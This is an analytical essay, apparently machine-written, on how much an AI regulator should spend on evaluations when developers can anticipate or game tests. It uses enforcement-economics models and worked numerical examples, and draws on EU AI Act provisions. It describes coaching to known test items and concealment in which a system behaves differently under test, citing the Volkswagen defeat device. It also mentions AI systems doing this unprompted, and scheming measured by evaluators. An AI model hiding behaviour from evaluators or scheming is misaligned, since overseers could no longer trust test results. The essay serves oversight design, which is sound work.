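# How Much a Regulator Should Spend on Evaluating AI Systems When Developers Can Anticipate the Tests

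## What the regulator has to decide

In AI regulation, an evaluation is any test, audit or inspection that a regulator uses to judge whether an AI system, or the firm that built it, meets a requirement. Governments have begun to write evaluations into law. Evaluations cost money and firms can anticipate them, a problem familiar to tax offices and emissions inspectors. A firm that expects a test can make its system safer, or it can make an unsafe system pass. Economists have modeled enforcement, auditing and test design to work out how much a regulator should spend when firms react to the spending, and whether it should publish its tests, choose them at random or keep them secret.

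The European Union now faces this decision under rules that make surprise evaluations hard to arrange. Suppose a developer is about to release a new general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, decides to evaluate it. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request access to the model, including its source code, but the request must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. Before making the request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's own testing and safeguards.

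The developer can also guess much of the tests' content. A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies the Act, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists its four main risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is publicly available on a site hosted by the Future of Life Institute, developers who sign should run light evaluations at set points during development and a full risk assessment before release. The AI Office is also buying tests. The European Commission's tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* asks contractors to build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission" and to bring in existing public ones, which developers can practise on as often as they like.

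Private tests cost money. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender at €9,080,000. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work on threat models, tests and assessments for the CBRN part alone. The European Commission's AI Office is also short of staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported just over 40 people in the office's AI safety unit, where the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100.

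### The choices on each side

The regulator makes four choices. The first is how much to spend on evaluating the developer. Running an existing benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) costs much less than red-teaming, in which specialists attack the system to find its failures, or an uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without the system. The second is how precise the evaluation should be, meaning how rarely it should pass an unsafe system or fail a safe one when nobody is gaming the test. More money usually buys more precision, but the two choices are separate because the regulator can move the pass mark for free, trading one kind of mistake for the other.

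The regulator also has to decide how predictable the test should be. A published test is cheap to run and gives an honest developer a clear target, while a private test has to be built, guarded, and replaced once developers have learned what is in it. Last, the regulator decides what happens when a system fails. In the EU, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market or fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A milder regulator might ask only for a repair and a second test. The four choices depend on one another. A heavier penalty can replace some testing, until the fine reaches its legal cap or the most the firm can pay, and a budget that is ample for a secret test may be far too small for one that developers have practised.

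The developer has three options. It can comply by doing the safety work the rule requires. It can violate openly, skipping the work without trying to hide the violation and hoping the evaluation misses it. Or it can violate and evade, skipping the work and paying for something that makes the system pass without making it safer.

Several models of AI regulation assume that firms always comply. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), firms either invest at least the required minimum in safety or stay out of the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) explicitly assumes perfect enforcement. These simplifications are reasonable for studying how firms share the cost of safety, but models in which no firm breaks the rule can't show how much a regulator should spend on evaluation.

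### Three ways of adapting to a test

Schools faced this problem before AI regulators did. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that a standardised test works if it leads students to learn the material, and does harm if they put their effort into cheating or tricks specific to the format. They quote a list of seven kinds of test preparation, some of them admirable, such as working harder and teaching more. Three of the less admirable kinds, reallocation, coaching and cheating, apply well to AI developers.

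A developer that reallocates does real safety work, but only in the areas the regulator tests. Suppose the evaluation covers questions about pathogens but not manipulation, and the developer trains its model to handle the first and moves staff off the second. The model is safer on pathogens, and the test result is accurate about that, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a result for the whole system. Better questions about pathogens would not help. The regulator has to test more areas, or areas the developer did not expect.

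Coaching means tuning the system to known test items. If a developer has the 200 questions of a public benchmark, it can train the model to refuse those questions and similar ones, which raises the score but barely changes the risk. New items prevent this until developers learn what they are.

Concealment, the equivalent of cheating, means making the system behave differently under test, or hiding what it does. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, collect cases from other industries. Diesel cars in the Volkswagen scandal carried software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. Some smartphones boost their performance during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them after a firmware update, and the new behaviour lay dormant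 for several months, which made it harder to detect. (What mainly worries Kovařík and colleagues is an AI system that does this without any instruction from its developer. In the enforcement models, the firm does the concealing.)

New test questions don't help if a system can recognise that it is being tested, so the regulator needs access inside the firm. The European Commission is looking into how to get it. In November 2026, it asked experts in its *Call for participants* about "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period.

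It can be hard to tell whether a developer's effort improves a model or only coaches it for the test. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses the example of employers who reward punctuality to raise productivity, which the evidence suggests does not work. The paper proves that anyone who succeeds in rewarding improvement must have solved a real problem of cause and effect. An AI regulator might face this problem with a model's refusal rate on dangerous requests. Training the model to refuse more is an improvement if refusals stop people from getting dangerous help, but it is coaching if users get the same help by rephrasing. The regulator needs to know which is the case before it sets the test.

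In the models, coaching and concealment both count as evasion. Reallocation is harder to classify as evasion because a developer that reallocates has complied with the part of the requirement that the regulator checks, so spending more on the same tests will never detect it.

### The symbols and the basic terms

Seven symbols are enough to write down the developer's problem and the regulator's.

| Symbol | Meaning |
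|---|---|
| m | Evaluation budget: what the regulator spends on evaluating one developer |
| p(m) | Detection probability: the chance that an evaluation costing m catches a developer that is non-compliant and does not evade |
| F | Penalty: what a developer loses when the regulator catches it, including fines and lost sales, up to a legal or financial cap |
| c | What a developer saves by skipping the safety work |
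| h | Harm: the expected loss to other people from a non-compliant system |
| g | The cost of evasion |
| φ | Remaining detection share: the fraction of the detection probability that survives evasion (1 means evasion is useless, 0 means it always works) |

The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. In a made-up example, skipping the safety work saves a developer c = €20 million, the penalty is F = €100 million, and the regulator's budget buys a detection probability of 0.3. A developer that violates openly then faces an expected penalty of 0.3 × 100 = €30 million. This is more than the €20 million it would save, so it would comply if its only options were to comply or violate openly.

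Now let it evade, at a cost of g = €5 million, with φ = 0.25. Only a quarter of the detection probability survives, so the chance of getting caught drops from 30% to 7.5%. The expected penalty falls to €7.5 million, and with the €5 million for evasion the total comes to €12.5 million. Evading is now the cheapest thing the developer can do. In symbols, it compares

- comply: c
- violate openly: p(m)F
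- violate and evade: g + φp(m)F

and picks the smallest. That pick is its best response, the option that leaves it best off given what the other side is doing. The comparison supposes a developer that cares only about average costs and can estimate all of these quantities, which is a lot to suppose. Harm, h, appears in none of the three lines, because the harm falls on other people. It belongs in the regulator's calculation, where it is the reason for spending anything at all.

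In an equilibrium, everyone is making their best response to everyone else's choices. Suppose there is no evasion, and the regulator and developer choose at the same time. If the developer is sure to comply, the regulator does best to save its money by not testing. But if the regulator isn't testing, the developer does best to violate. If the harm from a violation is large enough, testing is then worth the money again, and once the regulator tests, the developer prefers to comply. No pair of definite choices is therefore an equilibrium. The equilibrium is a mixture in which the regulator tests some of the time and the developer violates some of the time.

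The regulator can do better by moving first. It chooses and announces an evaluation policy, anticipating how the developer will respond once it sees the policy. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) applies the same order of moves to an institution that screens applicants. The institution chooses a selection rule, and the applicants then decide whether to improve or to manipulate what the institution can observe.

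Moving first works only if the developer believes the regulator will keep to the policy it announces. If the policy deters every developer, the regulator will find nothing year after year and will be tempted to cut the budget. The ability to keep to the policy despite that temptation is called commitment. A three-year testing contract probably provides a little commitment, since backing out of a contract is harder than skipping an inspection.

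Evaluations also go wrong by accident. A false pass is an unsafe system that passes, and a false fail is a safe one that fails. In the example, open violators get a false pass 70% of the time and evaders 92.5% of the time. False fails also weaken deterrence. If one safe system in ten failed, and failing cost its developer the full €100 million, a complying developer would expect to lose €10 million on top of the €20 million it spent on safety, which would make compliance as expensive as open violation.

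A statistically good test may still give developers the wrong incentives. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses the example of a likelihood ratio test, which in simple cases has the best possible chance of catching a violation for a given rate of wrongly flagging compliant systems. The paper notes that this test ignores what developers stand to gain, and adds a fee for entering the market and a value for the market itself. A developer whose system should fail will still apply whenever the chance of a false pass, times the value of the market, is larger than the fee.

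### Deterring violations and learning about risk

The discussion so far treats testing as a deterrent, but regulators also test to find out how dangerous a new system is. Article 92 lists the two purposes separately. It allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies, or to investigate risks on a European scale.

Britain evaluates AI systems almost entirely for the second purpose. The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saying that the country's AI Security Institute was evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, "to identify risks early". Developers give the institute access under voluntary agreements, and it has no regulation to enforce, so its evaluations carry no threat of a fine.

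Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing of this kind. They order tests by the severity of the danger each can reveal, and the regulator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Since a test cannot reveal a danger that is not there, any error in the estimate makes it too low. The size of the error depends on the sensitivity of the tests, which is roughly how densely and how well they cover each level of danger. If the sensitivity is a constant r, their formula gives a probability of e^(−rd) that the estimate falls short of the truth by more than d. The average shortfall is about 1/r, so doubling the sensitivity roughly halves it. With sparse testing, the regulator also notices late that a system has crossed a danger threshold. The model does not include a developer's decision about whether to break a rule.

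Deterrence and learning can call for quite different budgets. With a single developer whose costs the regulator knows, there is a deterrence threshold. The developer violates if the budget is below it, and spending more than the threshold doesn't change the developer's behaviour. Learning improves gradually, with each increase in sensitivity shrinking the error by less than the one before. A very large penalty can bring the deterrence threshold close to zero, but a regulator that spent only that much would know almost nothing about the systems on its market. Conversely, a thorough research programme with no penalty behind it may teach the regulator a great deal but deter nobody. Evasion undermines both purposes, because it makes violation cheaper for the developer and leaves the regulator with an estimate of danger that is too low but looks well supported.

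## The budget when developers cannot evade a test

The simplest model of enforcement excludes evasion, so the developer complies when the expected penalty, p(m)F, is at least c. The deterrence threshold is the smallest budget that makes this true.

To express the threshold in euros, the regulator needs to know how fast detection improves with spending. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, assume that each additional sum raises the chance of catching a violator by less than the one before. One curve with this shape is p(m) = 1 − exp(−m/5), where m is spending in millions of euros. The first million raises the detection probability from 0 to 0.18, while going from five million to six adds less than 0.07. The curve and the expected harm, h = 50, are made up, while c = 20 and F = 100 come from the earlier example. All three amounts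 are in millions of euros.

The developer complies once p reaches 20/100 = 0.2. Solving 1 − exp(−m/5) = 0.2 gives m = −5 ln(0.8), so about €1.12 million of testing is enough to make the developer spend €20 million on safety. Raising p to 0.3, as in the earlier example, would cost €1.78 million and deter the developer no better.

For any penalty larger than c, the threshold on this curve is 5 ln(F/(F − c)).

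| Penalty F (€ million) | Detection probability needed | Evaluation budget needed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 2.55 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 5.49 |
| 15 | more than 1 | no budget works |

Cutting the penalty from 100 to 30 multiplies the required budget by almost five, because the regulator needs a higher chance of catching the developer, and each increase in that chance takes more spending than the last. With a penalty of 15, even perfect tests would not deter the developer, because it would rather lose 15 than spend 20.

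The developer's choice does not depend on harm, so the threshold with F = 100 would still be €1.12 million if h were 500 instead of 50.

### Heavy penalties and rare checks

The table suggests that a regulator could easily save money by raising the penalty and testing less. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked how much a state should spend on enforcing a law and how severely it should punish offenders. He noted that this amounts to asking how many offences the state should permit and how many offenders it should let go. He treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

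Polinsky and Shavell (1998) show in *Public Enforcement of Law* how a state can spend less on enforcement by raising fines. Suppose the fine is $4,000 and the state catches a quarter of offenders, so an offender expects to pay $1,000. If the state raises the fine to $10,000 and catches only a tenth, the expected payment is still $1,000. An offender who cares only about averages behaves as before, but the state spends much less on catching people. The state can keep raising the fine and catching fewer offenders until the fine reaches the most that offenders can pay. Polinsky and Shavell credit Becker with suggesting this, though they add that much of his analysis implicitly assumes fines below the maximum.

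The argument is particularly strong when a firm can avoid the fine by meeting a standard, such as a rule requiring specified safety work. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the cheapest way to get firms to comply with such a rule is to combine the highest possible sanction with the lowest probability of detection that still deters violations. If every firm complies and the tests never fail a compliant firm, nobody pays the fine, so raising it adds no cost.

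Large penalties may not fully make up for a low chance of detection. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than the severity of punishment does. If AI developers respond the same way, a 2% chance of losing €1 billion would deter them less than a 20% chance of losing €100 million, even though the expected loss is €20 million in both cases.

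Fines also cost money to impose. In their 1990 paper, Polinsky and Shavell separate fixed enforcement costs, such as testing the water in a lake, from variable costs, such as prosecuting each polluter. They find that the best fine is the harm divided by the detection probability, plus the cost of imposing the fine. If the harm is $10,000, the chance of detection is 50% and a fine costs $3,000 to impose, the best fine is $23,000. A polluter then expects to pay $11,500, which covers the $10,000 harm and the $1,500 the state expects to spend on imposing the fine. If fines are expensive enough to impose, the best enforcement budget is zero.

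In AI regulation, the evaluation budget would be a fixed cost, while the cost of going to court over a fine would be variable. A regulator that spends enough to reach the deterrence threshold avoids the court costs because the developer complies. One that spends slightly less pays for the tests, and sometimes for court as well, without changing the developer's behaviour, so on deterrence grounds alone it would do better to spend nothing.

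Polinsky and Shavell also expect offenders facing larger fines to resist them more strongly, for example by hiding assets, and to try harder to avoid detection. Raising the penalty would then reduce detection, so it might save less testing than the table suggests, or none.

The best level of enforcement also depends on whether offenders are risk-averse, meaning that they would rather pay a fixed sum than face a gamble with the same average cost. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, studies this for acts that society would like everyone to avoid. If some people still offend, a rare and enormous fine exposes them to a lot of risk, which Kaplow counts as a loss to society. The state can reduce this loss by lowering the fine and checking more often. In one of his numerical examples, the best fine is 9.84, although offenders could pay about 11.9. The state can also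 spend enough on detection to deter everyone, so that nobody bears the risk. In another example, the best detection probability is 0.0083 when offenders don't mind risk, which leaves a tenth of the population undeterred, and 0.0394 when they do, which deters everyone. Risk aversion is probably a minor concern for a large AI company, whose shareholders can spread their risk, but it could matter for a small firm that a single fine would bankrupt.

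### When the spending is worth it

A fine moves money from the developer to the state, so it is neither a gain nor a loss to society. In the example, a violation costs society 50 in harm, while compliance costs 20 in safety work plus the evaluation budget. Deterrence therefore saves society up to 30. With F = 100, compliance costs 21.12 in total and saves 28.88, and with F = 30 it costs 25.49 and saves 24.51.

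Testing is worthwhile unless the threshold is above 30, which on this curve happens when F is below about 20.05, so almost any penalty large enough to deter is worth backing with tests. If the harm h were only 22, compliance would be worth just 2 before paying for the tests. Spending 1.12 would still make sense with F = 100, but spending 5.49 with F = 30 would not.

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows c, the cost of the safety work, but it usually won't. It can instead set the expected penalty equal to the harm, as in Polinsky and Shavell's formula. Any developer that can prevent 50 of harm for less than 50 then complies. With F = 100, this requires a detection probability of 0.5 and a budget of 3.47, about three times what a regulator that knew c would spend.

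The regulator could also accept some violations. Suppose that c varies evenly from 0 to 40 across developers and that F = 45. To deter all of them, the regulator would have to spend 10.99 on each. Total cost to society is lowest at a budget of 6.67 per developer, which leaves the 17% of developers with the highest safety costs in violation. Averaged over all developers, deterring that 17% would cost another 4.32 and save society only 2.30. Polinsky and Shavell, and also Kaplow, make the general point that complete deterrence often costs more than it is worth.

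Testing may be worthwhile even if it can't deter, provided that the regulator tests before release and keeps failed systems off the market. The developer with F = 15 violates whatever the regulator does, but each time the tests catch it, they prevent 50 of harm. If the system is worth little to its users, more testing is worthwhile until another million prevents less than a million of harm, which happens at a budget of about 11.5 and a detection probability of 0.9. This is ten times the budget that deters a developer facing a penalty of 100, because the threat of a penalty can deter violations even when the tests would miss most of them.

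### Doubling inspections in India

The model implies that more checks should increase compliance, at least among firms near the threshold. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment that tested this with an Indian environmental regulator. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The treated plants increased their compliance only slightly.

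This weak response doesn't contradict the model. In the made-up example, doubling the budget from 0.5 to 1 raises the expected penalty from 9.5 to 18.1, which is still below 20, so the developer keeps violating. Doubling the budget from 0.6 to 1.2 raises the expected penalty from 11.3 to 21.3, so the developer complies. If most plants were either far below the threshold or already above it, doubling inspections would change little.

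Duflo and colleagues suggest instead that the random inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. Using a model fitted with the help of the experiment, they estimate that the regulator's own inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the weak effect of the random inspections, which the experiment measured directly.

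Doubling an AI regulator's evaluation budget may therefore not double compliance. Only a few developers build the most capable systems, so an AI regulator may gain less than the Indian regulator did from choosing whom to inspect. But it still has to choose what to test for, and extra tests for risks that a system doesn't pose would do as little good as extra visits to clean plants.

The Indian regulator targeted its inspections well even though it knew little about what each plant emitted. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator may know even less, because a new system can pose risks that nobody has measured in earlier ones.

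### Testing when nobody knows the harm

The enforcement model takes h as known. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) instead assume that neither the developer nor society knows how much harm a newly built system will do to outsiders. In the first period, the developer can sell the system to everyone or run a trial with a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, and a large enough trial is certain to. In the second period, the system either goes on general sale or comes off the market. They call the trial beta testing and count red-teaming as part of it.

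An unregulated developer considers only its own small share of the harm, so it runs too large a trial and then releases some systems that do more harm than good. The right trial size depends on the ratio of what society expects to gain by learning more before the second period to the net loss from letting one more person use the system now. A parameter α between 0 and 1 describes how the chance of learning something grows with the size of the trial. If α is 0.5, the best trial size grows with the square of the ratio, so doubling the value of the information quadruples the number of users in the trial, until the trial is large enough to be certain to be informative.

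Economists' usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a tax equal to the harm. In this model, the tax works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose the regulator expects a release to do €50 million of harm, the developer expects €10 million, and the release is worth €30 million to the developer. The regulator would rather stop the release, but the developer goes ahead because it expects to pay only €10 million in tax.

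The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm that the regulator itself expects. But an optimistic developer also overrates the trial because it expects good news, so it wants a larger trial than is best for society. The tax has to correct for this optimism, and the right correction depends on what the developer believes. The regulator can't observe those beliefs, and the developer pays less if it pretends to be more worried than it is. The best simple tax per user is therefore based on an average over the kinds of developer the regulator might face, and it generally leads to a trial that is too large or too small for the actual developer.

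Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-stage rule does better. The regulator first decides whether the system can go straight to general release or needs a trial, and limits the number of users in the trial. After the trial, it approves the system or withdraws it. This rule achieves the best outcome for society even if the regulator never learns what the developer believes and the developer cannot pay for all the damage it might cause.

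A fine for skipping specified safety work also avoids part of the problem, because the developer compares c with p(m)F whether or not it thinks the system is dangerous. But the comparison depends on the developer's own estimate of p(m), so a firm that underestimates its chance of detection may skip the work even when the budget is above the threshold.

The two-stage result depends on three assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that the developer can't influence what the trial reveals, which rules out evasion. The second is that the regulator can undo a release, which it can't do once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) have been available for anyone to download. The third is that the developer has already built the system. In an earlier version under the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let the developer choose how innovative the system is. Testing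 followed by approval then no longer guarantees the best outcome, because the developer may pick a level of innovation that isn't best for society.

### What underfunded tests miss

Guerreiro and colleagues don't include an evaluation budget. In their model, the downside of gathering information is the harm to people in the trial. Bova and colleagues' model of dangerous-capability testing is closer to a regulator's budget decision, because the sensitivity of the tests depends on how much someone invests in them.

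Their numbers are illustrative. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, set the threshold that a regulator cares about at 5, and let AI systems move up the scale by one point per time step. With thorough testing, the warning comes on average half a step after a system crosses the threshold. With a quarter of the sensitivity, it comes 1.5 steps late, and there is a chance of just under 10% that it never comes. (The averages leave out the cases with no warning at all.)

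Suppose that testing is sparser above 6, perhaps because evaluators had no money to design harder tests. The thorough regulator still misses the crossing only about 10% of the time, but the less thorough one misses it about 40% of the time. The chance of a miss is exp(−S), where S is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the top of the scale. The less thorough regulator has a sensitivity of 0.5 for one point and 0.1 for each of the other four, so S is 0.9 and the chance of a miss is about 0.41. If the threshold lies well inside the sparsely tested range, both regulators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

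Bova and colleagues then consider what happens when funding for new tests falls as competition between developers increases. At first, estimates of danger improve because the early money paid for tests of dangers that systems haven't reached yet. Then systems become more dangerous than the tests can measure, and a large error appears just past the threshold. A regulator watching its own results would see little wrong until then. The longer it puts off building good tests, the more it has to spend, in less time, for even a moderate chance of catching the danger. For a fixed budget, Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current level of danger with tests for more severe dangers.

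The paper doesn't calculate how large the budget should be, but its model gives an answer once errors are assigned a monetary cost. Suppose sensitivity, r, costs k per unit, and error in the estimate costs society L per unit. The average error is about 1/r, so the total cost is L/r + kr. This is lowest when r = √(L/k), which makes the budget √(Lk). If errors become four times as costly, the regulator should spend twice as much on learning. The deterrence threshold, by contrast, does not depend on the size of the harm.

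This formula requires a figure for sensitivity, which Bova and colleagues found hard to get from real evaluations. They looked at tests of OpenAI's o1 and other models by the AI evaluation organisations Apollo Research and METR. Apollo Research gave the share of responses in which a model schemed, meaning that it used deception to pursue a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want. METR gave pass rates on software and research tasks. These figures describe what the models did on the tests, but don't give the chance that the tests would miss a real danger.

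## How evasion raises the budget a regulator needs

In the made-up example, €1.12 million of testing is enough because the developer can only comply or violate openly. Suppose it can also pay g to make an unsafe system pass, which cuts its chance of getting caught from p to φp. It will comply only if both kinds of violation cost it at least as much as the safety work, so the regulator needs both

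- pF ≥ c, which rules out open violation
- g + φpF ≥ c, which rules out evasion

Take F = 100, c = 20, g = 5 and φ = 0.25 as before, with all sums in millions of euros. Open violation costs the developer 100p on average, and evasion costs it 5 + 25p. Evasion becomes cheaper once p passes 5/75, or about 0.067, which requires a budget of only 0.35. Beyond that point, the regulator has to make evasion unattractive, and 5 + 25p reaches 20 only when p is 0.6. On the same detection curve, this requires a budget of −5 ln(0.4) = 4.58, about four times the baseline.

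In general, the detection probability needed to rule out evasion is (c − g)/(φF), which is higher when evasion is cheaper or more effective. Evasion raises the deterrence threshold only if g is less than (1 − φ)c, which is 15 here. If evasion cost a developer 16, open violation would be cheaper than evasion at any budget below the old threshold, and at the old threshold the developer would comply.

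The budget is very sensitive to φ. With g fixed at 5, the thresholds are as follows.

| Remaining detection share φ | Detection probability needed | Evaluation budget needed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 4.58 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 6.93 |
| 0.16 | 0.94 | 13.86 |
| 0.15 or less | 1 or more | no budget works |

If φ is 0.1, evasion costs the developer at most 5 + 10 = 15, even when the tests would catch every open violator. That is less than the 20 the developer saves, so no testing budget deters it. The regulator would instead have to raise the penalty above 150, make evasion more expensive, or raise φ, for example by keeping the test secret. Raising φ from 0.25 to 0.5 would save 2.80 in testing per developer, so a regulator that wants only deterrence should pay at most that much per developer for the change.

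### Why a medium-sized budget can be worse than none

Unlike a fine, evasion counts as a loss to society because it uses engineers' time and money that could have gone to something useful. The table adds up harm, safety work, evasion and testing at several budgets.

| Evaluation budget | What the developer does | Chance of catching it | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | violates openly | 0 | 50 |
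| 0.30 | violates openly | 5.8% | 50.3 |
| 1.12 | evades | 5.0% | 56.1 |
| 3.00 | evades | 11.3% | 58.0 |
| 4.58 | complies | no violation to catch | 24.6 |

A budget of 3 costs society 58 (50 in harm, 5 in evasion and 3 in testing), compared with 50 if there were no tests. In the baseline, a regulator that spent too little wasted only its own money, but here it also causes the developer to waste 5. The developer's system still reaches the market, and it now has a passing result.

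Spending the full 4.58 is well worth it, and stopping halfway would be an expensive mistake. The full budget brings the total cost to society to 24.6, compared with 21.1 in the baseline, so the possibility of evasion adds only about 3.5 if the regulator spends enough.

The regulator's records would be a poor guide to its progress. At a budget of 0.30 it catches 5.8% of violators, and at 1.12 it catches 5%, because the developer has switched from open violation to evasion. The catch rate does not return to its peak of 6.7% until the budget reaches 1.55. A regulator that saw its catch rate fall after it increased spending could easily mistake the drop for greater care by developers.

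The totals improve a little if the regulator tests before release and keeps failed systems off the market. With a budget of 3 million, the chance of catching an evader is 0.113, so testing prevents about 5.6 million of harm. That is still less than the 8 million that the regulator and developer together spend on testing and evasion. A budget just below 0.35 million does better because the developer doesn't yet evade, and a third of a million in tests prevents about 3.3 million of harm. So a regulator that can't afford 4.58 million should spend very little, whether or not it can block a release.

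For a much more dangerous system, a large budget can be better even if it doesn't deter evasion, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose φ is 0.1, so that deterrence is impossible, harm is 500, and the regulator can block failed systems. The best large budget is about 11.5. It prevents 45 of harm, for a net gain of 28.5 after subtracting the costs of testing and evasion. A budget of 0.28, too small to provoke evasion, gives a net gain of about 27 with a fortieth of the spending.

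This analysis assumes that the regulator knows φ, but it will usually have to guess, and guessing too high can cost far more than guessing too low. Suppose the regulator spends 4.58 because it thinks φ is 0.25, but φ is really 0.2. The developer evades, and the total cost is 59.6. If the regulator instead spends 6.93 and φ turns out to be 0.25, it has wasted only 2.35. It should therefore spend the larger sum if it thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that φ is 0.2. Spending more helps only if some affordable budget would deter evasion, so it doesn't protect the regulator if φ might be as low as 0.1.

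### Whether heavier penalties solve the problem

Raising the penalty appears to lower the required budget more with evasion than without it. Doubling F from 100 to 200 cuts the threshold by 2.80, from 4.58 to 1.78, compared with 0.59 in the baseline. The heavier penalty also achieves deterrence in cases where testing alone fails, because the deterrent to an evader is φ multiplied by F.

Whether this holds more generally depends on how evasion works, and enforcement theory was slow to examine that. Sanchirico (2006) complained in *Detection Avoidance* that the theory gave the state's efforts to catch offenders a decisive role and largely ignored offenders' efforts to avoid being caught. An early exception was Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), in which offenders can spend money to lower their chance of being caught and fined. Malik finds that the highest possible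 fine is not necessarily the best one, because society bears the cost of that effort.

Malik's result seems to contradict the example, in which a higher penalty always helps. The difference comes partly from whether everyone is deterred. If every developer complies, nobody pays for evasion, and a heavier penalty costs nothing. *On avoidance activities in fishery enforcement models* points out that fines are costly in Malik's model only when they deter some people and not others. Those who still offend react to a bigger fine by hiding more.

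The form of evasion also affects the budget. In the example, evasion cuts the detection probability by three-quarters, whatever that probability is, so whether evasion pays depends only on the expected penalty, pF. A regulator can therefore double the fine and halve the detection probability without changing the developer's decision, which saves money on tests, as Becker's argument implies.

Suppose instead that evasion still costs 5 but lowers the detection probability by a fixed 0.1. It saves the developer 0.1F in expected fines, so it is worthwhile only if the fine F is above 50. Suppose also that there are two developers the regulator can't tell apart, and that safety work costs one of them 20 and the other 60. Harm is 50, so society is better off if the second developer doesn't do the work.

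With a fine of 100, the regulator needs a detection probability of 0.25 to make the low-cost developer comply. Testing at that level costs 1.44 per developer. The high-cost developer spends 5 on evasion, which brings the total cost of testing and evasion to 7.88. With a fine of 45, neither developer evades, because spending 5 would save only 4.5. The regulator has to spend more on testing, 2.94 per developer, but the total is only 5.88. Any fine above 50 gives a higher total. The regulator would still need a detection probability above 0.1 and the high-cost developer would still evade, so the total could not fall below 6.05.

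Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extends Malik's analysis to the case where enforcement and avoidance are strategic complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. The example with φ has this feature, because evasion removes a share of the detection probability, and that share is a larger amount when the regulator tests more. Langlais shows that the highest possible fine is always best if offenders' avoidance responds more to how often the state punishes than to how severely. In that case, rare checks with a huge fine provoke less hiding than frequent checks with a modest one. In the two-developer example, evasion responds only to the size of the fine, and the highest fine is not best.

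Offenders can also hide their gains instead of the offence. For that case, Langlais (2007), in *Too much or not enough crimes?*, finds that a fine below the maximum is never best. A developer that moved money out of reach of a fine would be doing something similar.

Langlais also finds that a more repressive policy can lead to fewer arrests, as in the example, while offenders may commit more crimes. Society may still end up closer to the ideal number of crimes, which in such models is usually not zero. The example can't reproduce the increase in crime, because raising the budget or the penalty never makes violation more attractive there and so never turns a complying developer into a violator. *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models an offender who can develop new ways of hiding and an inspector who can invest in catching up. In that model, high fines or heavy monitoring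 can start an arms race that raises the average amount of fraud.

### Paying developers not to evade

A regulator could reduce wasteful evasion by encouraging violators to report themselves, an approach Innes (2001) studies in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*. Someone who reports has no reason to spend money on avoiding detection, so society saves that cost. Innes finds that self-reporting can sometimes also let the government deter offences with less enforcement effort.

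In the two-developer example, suppose the fine stays at 100 and the detection probability rises slightly, to 0.26. Evasion then costs a developer 5 + 16 = 21 on average. The regulator now lets each developer either declare that it hasn't done the safety work and pay 20.5, or claim to comply and take the test. The low-cost developer does the safety work, because 20 is less than 20.5. The high-cost developer declares its violation, because 20.5 is less than 21. Neither developer evades, and the regulator has to test only the one that claims to comply. The total cost of testing and evasion falls from 7.88 to 1.51.

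The arrangement also sorts developers by the cost of their safety work without the regulator having to know that cost. Malik makes the related point that avoidance costs give the state a reason to screen people when it is better not to deter every offence.

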